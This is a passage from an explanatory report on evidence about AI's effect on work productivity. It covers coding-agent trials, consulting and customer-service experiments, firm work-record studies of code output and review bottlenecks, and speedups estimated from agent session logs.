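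A trial with a control group also needs a lot of data to detect a small gain. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many observations, and with a few hundred tasks METR could barely tell a 4% gain from a 9% loss. A trial needs far fewer observations to detect a large gain. If agents now make ordinary tasks several times as fast, a short trial with well-paid developers could show it, provided enough of them agreed to take part.

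Developers turned down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing because they didn't want to do it without AI, which shows something about how much they like it. But that doesn't prove AI makes them faster. Many participants in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down, and they may have valued the lower effort. Self-reports aren't enough on their own to establish a speedup either, even though the median speedup reported in a survey by METR (2026) was 3x.

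Even a perfect trial today would have a different baseline from one in early 2025. A developer who has spent a year giving her work to agents has probably forgotten parts of her own code and lost some practice at writing it, so she may take longer to do a task by hand than she would have before agents existed. In that case, the trial would accurately measure how much she would slow down if she lost the agents now, but it would overstate how much faster she is with them than she was before they existed.

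## Experiments in consulting, office work and customer service

Researchers have tested AI in many jobs besides programming, though usually as an assistant rather than an agent. Most of these experiments gave consultants, managers or support workers a chat window or suggested replies. One experiment, at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, used an agent that dealt with customers itself. The gains varied a lot with the task and the worker's existing skill.

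### Two consulting tasks that looked equally hard

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) first did a task without AI, to measure how good they were at such work. They were then randomly assigned to work with no AI, with GPT-4, which was the most capable AI model available at the time, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to instruct it.

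About half of the consultants had to develop a shoe for a neglected market in 18 steps, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the steps and reached the last one in 25.1% less time than those without it, a speedup of 1.34x. Human graders scored their answers 30% to 34% higher.

The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most room to grow. The company's spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with insiders contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the task with BCG so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted in the material.

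| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Correct recommendations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 1.35 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 1.37 |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 26 minutes | 1.37 |

On average, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. They also finished sooner, and their write-ups scored higher for coherence, so a manager who looked only at speed and polish would have thought AI helped. The number of correct recommendations per hour was almost the same in all three groups, but a client can't tell which recommendations are wrong. Backing the wrong brand could lose the client far more money than the 12 minutes a consultant saved were worth.

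Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks that AI helps with and tasks that it makes worse a "jagged frontier", because it doesn't match what people find easy or hard. The experiment shows that this boundary existed for GPT-4, but not what share of a consultant's tasks GPT-4 made worse, because the researchers chose the brand task so that the model would fail. A current model might well solve it. The more lasting finding is that consultants relied too much on AI even on a familiar kind of problem, one that BCG uses in job interviews. The GPT-4 group that received training did worst, though its gap with the other GPT-4 group is small enough to be chance.

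### Analytical tasks and tasks that need other tools

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tried to measure how quickly productivity gains grow as models improve. The experiment included over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. About 90% of applicants failed the screening. Each participant did a task from their own profession, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

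With AI, the average grade rose from about 3.3 to 3.9, and pay per minute, excluding the bonus, rose by $0.56, which Merali reports as an 81% increase. But the average time per task fell by only 101 seconds, out of nearly 27 minutes, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The two results are compatible because pay per minute is calculated for each participant and then averaged. Someone who finishes in five minutes earns $3 a minute and someone who takes 50 minutes earns $0.30, so a few very quick participants can raise the average a lot. The 81% rise is also measured against $0.69, which appears to be the estimate for one reference task. Compared with the control group's plain average of $0.98, the rise was about 50%.

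The gain also depended on the kind of task. AI raised pay by $0.83 a minute on analytical tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test or writing a report. It raised pay by only $0.18 a minute on tasks that needed several steps in other software, such as building a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it. If AI had no effect on these multi-step tasks, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about half the time. The difference between the two gains is only just significant (p = 0.05).

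Merali calls the tasks in the second group "agentic", but participants had a text-only chatbot with limited access to tools, not an agent. It could write out the timetable, but the participant still had to build the chart and send the email. Merali acknowledges that this may underestimate what current models can do. The $0.18 therefore measures how much an assistant helps when a person has to operate the tools, not the gain from giving the same task to an agent that can use the spreadsheet itself.

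Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, a rate that would double speed in a little over eight years. The reduction was 10.7% a year for analytical tasks and 4.8%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for tasks that needed other tools. But this calculation treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the 8% mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any model. Among AI users only, a model trained with ten times as much computing power cut the time by about 6%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The evidence that newer chatbots saved these workers more time is therefore fairly weak.

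Merali also projects that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The projection starts from the 81% figure and uses Hulten's approximation, which is inaccurate for large speedups. The same calculation starting from the 1.07x speedup in average time would give about 7%, though that leaves out the better grades.

On the analytical tasks, the average quality score was 3.5 for people without AI, over 6 for the best models working alone, and about 4.35 for people using AI, whichever model they had. People improved the drafts of weaker models but made those of the strongest models worse. Participants had good reason to keep an excellent draft, since a grade of 5 doubled their pay, so many of them probably couldn't recognise one. If this also happens with agents, people will sometimes make an agent's work worse by revising it. But these were short, self-contained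 writing tasks, and a person who knows the client may well have more to add.

*AI and the future of work* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a pilot with a broader group of workers. AISI gave 500 people recruited through Prolific four tasks based on activities that many occupations share. Some had a language model from early 2025 and some had no AI. With AI, people scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. These figures imply that tasks took about 22% less time, but the change in time was not statistically significant.

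The average combines very different results from the four tasks. AI raised scores by 22% on a monitoring task and 23% on drawing up technical specifications, without saving significant time on either. On explaining information to other people, it cut the time by 42% and left the score unchanged. It made no significant difference on the fourth task, planning and prioritising work. AISI notes that planning was the only open-ended task, which fits the tests of agents in which models did worse at open-ended work. But human and AI graders also agreed least about the planning answers, and noisy grades make a real gain harder to detect. AISI describes all the results as preliminary.

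### Customer service with an assistant

Customer service suits productivity research because companies already record how long each conversation takes and whether the customer comes back. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers who received an AI assistant at different times, and used those differences in timing to estimate its effect. On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour.

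Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, and their output rose by 30% to 34%. The most experienced and skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023, working paper) suggest that the assistant spreads the habits of the better workers to the rest. This is plausible because the assistant learned from successful workers' conversations with customers. The review *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) also supports this explanation, reporting that the same worker gained more on rare problems, with which they had less practice.

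*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran with a similar tool in early 2024. It covered 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job, who handled 2.56 million chats. About half of the workers had an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send a suggestion as it was, edit it or ignore it, and they used one in about a fifth of their chats.

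The average gains were small. Workers with the assistant identified the problem in 7.9% less time, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer a customer stayed the same, which is probably why customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

The assistant raised ratings most for the workers who had been rated lowest, and lowered them for those who had been rated highest. Ni and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their earlier ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth, 0.19 in the second and 0.08 in the third, and had no clear effect in the fourth. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points.

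Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way the best workers handled several chats at once. When these workers used it, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, mainly in the later stages of a chat, when the assistant no longer gave suggestions. Their customers were also more likely to come back within ten minutes. In the weeks before the experiment, chats that workers left for longer had lower ratings.

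Ni and colleagues found no evidence for four other explanations. The best workers didn't get different kinds of problem or less accurate suggestions. They didn't rely on the assistant too much, since they used it in 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the weakest workers. They took no longer to decide whether to accept a suggestion, and they had no more chats to handle than similar workers without the tool.

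The analysis is careful, but the disruption seems too small to explain the 0.28-point fall in ratings. The estimated 27% increase in time away applies to a worker who goes from never using the assistant to using it in every chat. The best workers used it in 18% of chats, which implies an increase of about 5%, or nine seconds in an average chat. Ni and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with disruption but doesn't prove it.

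The estimated gain for the weakest workers may also be too large. Some of the people who rank lowest in one month had bad luck, and their ratings usually recover the next month without help, which is called regression to the mean. Comparing them with similar workers who didn't get the assistant should remove this recovery from the estimate. But the weakest workers' ratings rose by 0.80 with the assistant, from 2.18 to 2.98, which is almost exactly the estimated effect. That would mean the weakest workers without the assistant didn't recover at all, so the estimate may include some ordinary recovery. The same problem would exaggerate the decline among the top workers, though some decline is still believable because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found one.

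### Customer service with an agent

In August 2024, Alibaba tested an agent that talked to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 support workers, 302 of whom supervised the agent while continuing to handle other chats. Alibaba gave the agent only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the experiment. A monitoring program called in the worker when the agent got stuck or the customer became frustrated, and workers could also choose to take over.

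Chats with standard problems were 16.8% shorter for workers who had the agent, a speedup of 1.2x. Across all of their chats the reduction was 3.2%, or 1.03x. Customers with standard problems were no more likely to come back, but they rated the service 0.41 points lower. Wang and colleagues then compared the chats that the agent handled with similar ones that a person handled from the start:

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
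|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished it alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | no clear change |
| Program called in the worker because the problem was too hard | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Program called in the worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points lower (borderline) |

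The agent completed 35% of chats on its own, and these accounted for all the time saved. Each chat it failed to complete took longer than if a person had handled it from the start.

When the agent finished a chat alone, however, the worker spent time only on supervising it, so the saving in labour was probably larger than 64.6%. Such chats were rare, because the agent was allowed to handle only 5.8% of chats and finished 35% of those, or about one chat in fifty overall. Even a perfect agent would have saved little labour overall until Alibaba let it handle more kinds of problem.

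The comparison in the table isn't entirely fair. The chats in the third row are there because the customer became frustrated, whereas the comparison group includes customers who stayed calm, so some of the lower ratings would probably have occurred with a human too. For chats that the agent finished alone, the bias favors the agent, because they probably went smoothly in part because they were easy. Customers still rated these chats 0.86 points lower but were no more likely to return. That is fairly strong evidence that customers disliked how the agent communicated, even when it solved the problem.

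Workers also put less effort into the chats they took over when customers were frustrated. They sent fewer messages, replied more slowly and made fewer suggestions. Wang and colleagues think that by then the workers saw little chance of saving the chat, and that stepping in earlier would help. The figures for unprompted takeovers support this, though workers may have chosen chats that were easier to save.

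Some of the benefit appeared in the 94% of chats that the agent never touched. Workers who had the agent finished these chats 1.8% sooner, and their ratings were 0.09 points higher. According to their activity records, they also switched away from these chats less often. This is a small real-world example of the focus mechanism that Gans and Goldfarb describe. The assistant, by contrast, seems to have led Alibaba's best workers to switch between chats more.

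### Whether AI narrows the gap between workers

Several of these studies suggest that AI helps weaker workers most and so narrows the performance gap between workers. At BCG, consultants who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved by 43% with GPT-4, and those in the top half by 17%. These figures compare each consultant's first task with a later one, so regression to the mean probably exaggerates the difference. Even so, both halves gained, and the customer service studies also suggest that weaker workers gain most.

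The simplest explanation is that a slow worker has more time to save. Suppose a task takes one person two hours by hand and another four. An agent succeeds 80% of the time, and both people need half an hour to instruct it and check the result. If they redo its failures by hand, the first now needs 0.9 hours on average and the second 1.3, so the slower person takes 1.4 times as long instead of twice as long. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* reports that among doctors who use AI to write up their notes, most of the time saved went to those who had been slow at paperwork.

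But the slower person may also be slower at checking the agent's work. If she needs an hour and a half to instruct the agent and judge its work, she averages 2.3 hours, which is now 2.6 times as long as her colleague takes. The same agent can therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending on whether weaker workers are also weaker at using AI.

Most of these studies compare colleagues hired through the same process. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) instead compares people with different levels of education. The less educated group had completed less than half of a university or similar course. The researchers asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to reply to an email from their boss about a business problem, using a report with text, a chart and a table, and randomly gave some of them an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

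Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.14. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The maximum score may account for some of the narrowing, because 21% of the more educated people with AI scored at least 9.75 out of 10 and had almost no room to do better, compared with 13% of the less educated people with AI.

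The gap in speed didn't narrow. AI saved the less educated group about a minute and the more educated group about a minute and a half, though that difference could be chance. When Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked follow-up questions about the same problem, the gap between the two groups was 0.20 standard deviations among people who had used it, compared with 0.30 among those who had never had it. The groups' understanding of the problem still differed more than their answers, which AI had made much more alike.

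The records of their chats help explain why. Among people who used the assistant, 64% of final answers included AI text copied in full, and this was more common in the less educated group. Among those who got a lot of help, people who spent little time on the task scored as well on it as people who spent longer, but they did about two-thirds of a standard deviation worse on the follow-up questions. This hardly matters to a firm that only needs the email, but it matters a great deal if the same person has to answer the boss's questions in a meeting.

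In other settings, AI has widened the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Cruces and colleagues describe an experiment by Otis and others that gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. On average it had no significant effect on revenue or profit, but owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Cruces and colleagues also cite a university debating competition in which stronger debaters gained more from AI.

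*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, proposes a rule that fits many of these results. AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplies expertise the weaker ones lack or when its output is reliably good, but it widens the gap or does harm when users have to judge what to accept. The Kenyan owners and the BCG consultants working on the brand problem both got open-ended advice and had to decide which of it to follow.

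The rule needs one change, because Alibaba's support workers were also free to reject any suggestion, and the weakest still gained most. Weaker workers' gains seem to depend on how well they would do by accepting every suggestion. Most suggestions about refunds or late deliveries are probably good enough to send, so a worker who can't tell good from bad loses little by accepting them all. In Argentina, pasting in the assistant's whole answer usually earned a high score. But a business owner who follows every suggestion may spend money on several bad ideas.

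Differences in skill with AI can also create a gap in gains. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. Gains from AI depended on how well people could get useful answers out of the model, sort through them and check them. People who were bad at this gained little, and some did worse than they would have without AI. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain. Giving people concept maps to structure the work made the results more even, so a firm may be able to close some of this gap with a standard procedure.

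The gap between stronger and weaker workers can also narrow without a productivity gain. At Alibaba, it narrowed partly because the best workers got worse. A company that wants good service might do better to give the assistant only to the weaker workers.

None of the studies that found a narrower gap between weaker and stronger workers tested an agent. An assistant helps a weaker worker write each reply, which is often what she finds hardest. An agent writes the whole reply, and she decides what to ask for and judges whether the result is right. Anand and Idan found that these skills matter most, so agents could plausibly favour people who are already good at their jobs. Some evidence from software companies suggests that experienced developers gain more from agents.

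## Company work records before and after agents arrive

Much of the evidence on whether experienced developers gain more comes from work records, which software companies collect automatically. When a developer fixes the discount bug, GitHub stores the lines she changed, the time her colleague took to review them and any corrections he asked for. Jira, which teams use to track tasks, stores the dates when someone opened and closed the bug's ticket. Her calendar stores her meetings. Nobody has to remember or estimate anything, and the records go back to before agents existed.

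Company work records count pieces of work rather than hours. Because the tools were not randomly assigned, researchers rely mostly on difference-in-differences comparisons between adopters and non-adopters.

### More code, but no clear rise in finished work

Chen and Stratton got their records from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers about 300 million events, such as commits, ticket updates and meetings, from about 700,000 workers at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. Jellyfish also tracks firms' use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, so Chen and Stratton could tell when each firm adopted these tools. They estimated the effects of assistants and agents separately.

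| Measure | After a firm adopts assistants | After a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more (could be chance) | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more (could be chance) | 23% more |
| Finished issues and projects | slightly more (could be chance) | slightly more (could be chance), 12% at most |

The last row counts the issues and "epics" that teams resolved in Jira. A team resolves an issue once the code for it is running in the live product, and an epic once it completes a feature or project. After firms adopted agents, both counts rose by amounts too small to distinguish from chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Pull requests rose by 23%, so at most about half of that increase carried through to resolved issues and epics, and possibly almost none did.

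Agents may still have increased finished work. These data are consistent with an 8% gain, which at a firm with 500 engineers would equal the work of 40 more engineers.

Chen and Stratton found no sign that firms used agents to finish the same work with fewer people. Total employment, measured from LinkedIn profiles, stayed level after firms adopted agents, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. The estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A firm that finished the same work with 10% fewer engineers would have raised output per engineer by 11%, so the records are consistent with a moderate gain that ticket counts would not show.

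If coding gets faster and something else limits output, developers should shift their time to that other work. Chen and Stratton looked for this shift in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* by sorting 17 million Jira issues into kinds of work. Before firms adopted AI, 54% of a worker's monthly tasks were coding that needs little knowledge of the company, the kind of work AI helps with most. That share rose by one percentage point after firms adopted assistants. Developers were apparently getting slightly more coding to do instead of moving to design, planning or review. The assistants in the analysis were Copilot and Cursor, and agents may have changed the mix more.

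### Code that waits for a reviewer

Chen and Stratton think code review delays the extra code that agents produce. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and spends half an hour on each pull request, so she reviews 20. If agents raise the number submitted to 25 and her pace stays the same, she still reviews 20 and the backlog grows by five a week. If each review now takes 36 minutes because the code needs more corrections, she reviews fewer than 17, and the team finishes less than it did before it had agents. To keep output from falling, she has to work longer or check less carefully.

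Larger changes probably don't explain why reviewers needed more time. Lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so the average pull request was only about 6% longer. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both how much code developers write and how good it is, and worse drafts take up reviewers' time. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written account of the paper, reports that reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request. It also describes a junior engineer on a project where only one senior colleague could approve changes, and that colleague reviewed the junior's work about once a week. A second approver might help a team like that more than a better agent would.

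Other explanations fit the same records. According to Pipeline Mag, some of the extra scrutiny may come from approval rules that firms tightened after outages. Jellyfish lists other reasons why output might not rise, including slow design decisions and often giving AI low-risk chores instead of features that customers want. Jellyfish sells tools for investigating such problems, so its list is best read as suggestions. But faster reviews won't help a firm finish more if it is short of good ideas for what to build.

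### A company that automated its reviews

One company changed its code review to deal with the extra code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code and did not limit their use.

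In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month, and by April 2026 the figure was 44.3. AI caused some of this 2.09x rise, but it's hard to tell how much. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect is 1.46x. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and the rest of the gain came as they used AI more. AI may not have caused all of that later gain, because developers who are busy for other reasons also use AI more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

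Pull requests across the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company turned to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

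So the company avoided the ten-hour reviewer's backlog mainly by having people check less. In the single-task formula, it cut the checking time and risked a higher share of missed mistakes. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is reassuring, but developers only undo the mistakes they notice. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7x, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

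He and colleagues had no ticket data, so they can't say whether the company finished twice as many features. Its developers may have doubled their pull requests while the product improved much more slowly, as Chen and Stratton's results would suggest.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured each stage between writing code and shipping it, using the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work under a developer's supervision, and autonomous agents. The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column counts only work that agents submitted themselves.

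| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not applicable |

A release is a packaged version of a program that people can install. Demirer and colleagues give no release figure for autonomous agents because those agents can't publish releases. The paper's headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases are the sums of the rows, and they combine people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with people who adopted agents in 2025. No single group of developers showed the whole increase.

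The effect on releases also varied by product, from a 29% increase among people who adopted Claude Code to almost none among those who adopted GitHub's supervised agent or OpenAI's Codex. The analysis includes only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, so it leaves out anyone who shipped a first program because an agent made it possible. This probably makes the estimate too low.

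To explain why the gain shrinks, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work. An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 best fit the autocomplete figures, so more code does little to make up for a shortage of human work at the next stage. With the values they fitted, even an unlimited supply of code would raise commits by only about 32% and releases by less than 10%. Supervised agents did better than that, and Demirer and colleagues think this is because they also help with commits and pull requests. The model assumes that developers don't shift time to the later stages when code becomes plentiful. If they did, more of the gain would reach those stages.

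Much of the gain disappears before anyone else sees the code. With autocomplete, it falls from 228% for lines of code to 36% for commits, which a developer makes on her own, and then hardly changes between pull requests and releases. AI tools also tend to write long-winded code, which would inflate the line count. Hua found that many developers on public GitHub have no reviewer and merge their own pull requests. Demirer and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that more code doesn't lead to proportionally more software, but weak evidence about waiting for a colleague's approval. Chen and Stratton's company records are a better guide to that.

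Demirer and colleagues tested their method on two coding tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, compared with 109% for supervised agents. Some of the Docker rise may be real, so 23% is an upper limit on how much the method exaggerates. According to the paper's disclosures, Demirer and Musolff are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. The results don't obviously favour Microsoft, since commits rose far more among adopters of Claude Code than among adopters of GitHub's own supervised agent.

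### Why one study finds 20% more commits and another 109%

Chen and Stratton found that commits rose by 20% after firms adopted agents, while Demirer and colleagues found a 109% rise among individuals who adopted supervised ones. Much of the gap may come from how the two studies define adoption. Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm from the date the firm adopts, including developers who never open the tool. If a third of a firm's developers use agents and produce 60% more commits, the firm produces only 20% more. Chen and Stratton say this is the likely reason their estimates are lower than others'.

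Demirer and colleagues also average percentage changes across people, which gives heavy weight to those who did little before. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. In the study's data, the least active quarter of adopters, who had averaged 0.4 commits a week, gained 217%, while the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21, gained 62%. Weighting each quarter by its commits lowers the 109% average to roughly 70%.

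The remaining difference may reflect who the adopters are. People who try a new agent on their public projects do so by choice, and those projects are often small and have no approval rules. An employee may get the same tool because her company bought it, and have to use it on an old program that many colleagues also change. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also used large, old projects.

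The firm-level figure is more useful to a firm deciding whether to buy agents for everyone, since some of its staff won't use them either. A developer who wants to know what she might gain by using an agent regularly would learn more from the individual figures, though they probably overstate the gain for people less keen on agents.

### Which developers gain most

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when the code editor Cursor made its agent the default way of working. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's summary of the results for Cursor, reports that organisations already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after the change, relative to the trend at organisations that didn't use it. The organisations using Cursor already had its autocomplete, so the 39% is on top of any gain from autocomplete. Lines and files per pull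 request stayed about the same, as did the share of merged changes that developers later reversed, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly.

All of the firms got the new default at about the same time, so the 39% would include the effect of anything else that affected Cursor's customers in those months, such as a better model. Firms that buy an AI editor early may also have been growing faster than other firms. These factors could explain why the figure is well above Chen and Stratton's 23% for pull requests.

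Less experienced developers accepted more of Cursor's autocomplete suggestions, while more experienced ones accepted more of the agent's code. The agent's acceptance rate rose by about 6% with each standard deviation of experience. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before letting it write code, and people who planned first accepted more of what it wrote. Experienced developers may be better at describing a task and recognising good work.

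A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean higher productivity, because someone who accepts more code might be choosing easier tasks, as Schulz acknowledges, or checking less carefully. Output data show a different pattern. At the company studied by He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the next grade up, though the differences between these grades could be due to chance. Managers gained most, at 86%, probably because they had written little code before.

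Demirer and colleagues did not measure skill, but they found that the least active developers gained the most in percentage terms. The ranking reverses in absolute terms, because a 217% gain on 0.4 commits a week is less than one extra commit, while a 62% gain on 21 commits is about 13. This may be why some people think agents mainly help beginners and others think they mainly help experts. Experienced developers seem to use agents differently, but these records don't show that they gain more in percentage terms.

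### Larger or better work that the counts miss

Counting finished issues would understate the gain if developers with agents took on bigger issues. Chen and Stratton tested for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue. The average predicted time didn't change after firms adopted agents, so issues probably didn't get bigger. This doesn't show whether the work got better, because a ticket may look the same even if an agent helped the developer add thorough tests or handle rare errors properly.

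Releases are a cruder measure, because a team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year however much it puts in each one. Demirer and colleagues' 20% increase could therefore understate the growth in what people ship. They also find that commits didn't get smaller after adoption, so developers probably weren't just dividing the same work into more pieces.

He and colleagues also checked whether developers at their company were splitting up their work to reach a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. This is decent evidence that they weren't, although a longer pull request can also mean wordier code. Bug fixes rose even faster, by 2.6x, but without tickets He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

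Quality could also be worse than the counts suggest. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with projects that did not. According to Robbes and colleagues' summary in *Agentic Much?*, work went faster in the first two months, while code complexity and warnings from automatic checking tools kept rising. If more complex code slows later work, a study that stops after a few months will overstate the tool's benefit.

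Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people use the additional software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level to about 13,000 a month. New releases on Google's app store recovered modestly after a long decline, while those on SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, did not accelerate. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the stores where the researchers could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

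Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps did little for consumers. That seems right for mass-market software, and we'd expect it if many of the new apps are "Cadillac tasks" that people do only because AI made them easy. But an app that one family uses every day would fail their test, and so would a good one that people take six months to discover. The app stores also leave out software that companies write for their own staff, and the firms Chen and Stratton studied may have put some of their effort there.

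### More time and newer models

Most of the firms had used agents for a year or less when these records ended, and firms often need longer than that to reorganise around a new tool. The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target only in the tenth month, after it had moved much of its code review to AI. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases also rose gradually, as they would if code takes months to reach users. A company that adopted agents in late 2025 and still reviewed code in the old way would have seen little gain by March 2026.

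Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November 2026 with records up to August, which cover 445 million events at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) had argued in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that agents now write code faster than developers can read it. The update corrected one of his claims, but he writes that it supports this main argument. So code review still seems to be the bottleneck after a few more months of data.

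The evidence on newer models conflicts. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The developers' gain in commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's strongest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The researchers attribute the growth in gains to better models rather than practice, but their sample ends in December, so they have only about a month of data on the rise.

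He and colleagues, by contrast, found that developers who used AI didn't pull further ahead of colleagues who didn't after three model releases, including Opus 4.5, although developers did gain more as they used AI more. By then nearly everyone at the company used AI, and only 36 developers were still working without it after the last release, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. It would also have missed any benefit that reached everyone at once, for instance through better AI reviewers.

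Hua's developers didn't slow down when they temporarily lost access to Fable 5. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the model came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended. Most had switched to Opus 4.8, so this compares two strong models. Their output was also rising slightly throughout, which would hide a small loss.

A better model could raise finished output without producing more code. If Chen and Stratton are right that poor drafts use up reviewers' time, a model that makes fewer mistakes would free that time even if it wrote no faster. Reviewers would first send back a smaller share of pull requests, and resolved issues should then rise, though the number of commits might not change.

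## Estimates read from logs of agent use

Company work records show what developers finished, but not how long they spent on it. Each agent session produces a log of what the person typed, what the agent did and when. Researchers have used these logs to estimate speedups without asking anyone to give up AI.

### From a session log to a speedup

Researchers collect logs of real agent sessions. A language model, called the judge, reads each log and estimates how long a skilled person would have needed to do the same work without AI. The speedup is that estimate divided by the time the user actually spent.

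In a study of its own staff, METR measured working time by counting every ten-minute window in which a person typed something. Suppose the developer with the faulty discount code types an instruction at 10:02, answers a question from the agent at 10:27 and approves the fix at 10:31. Her session would count as 30 minutes, and if the judge estimates two hours by hand, the speedup is 4x. If she then tests the checkout page from 10:40 to 11:10 without typing anything to the agent, the session still counts as 30 minutes, but including the extra half hour would cut her speedup to 2x. The method can also overstate her time, because a five-word reply can count as ten minutes.

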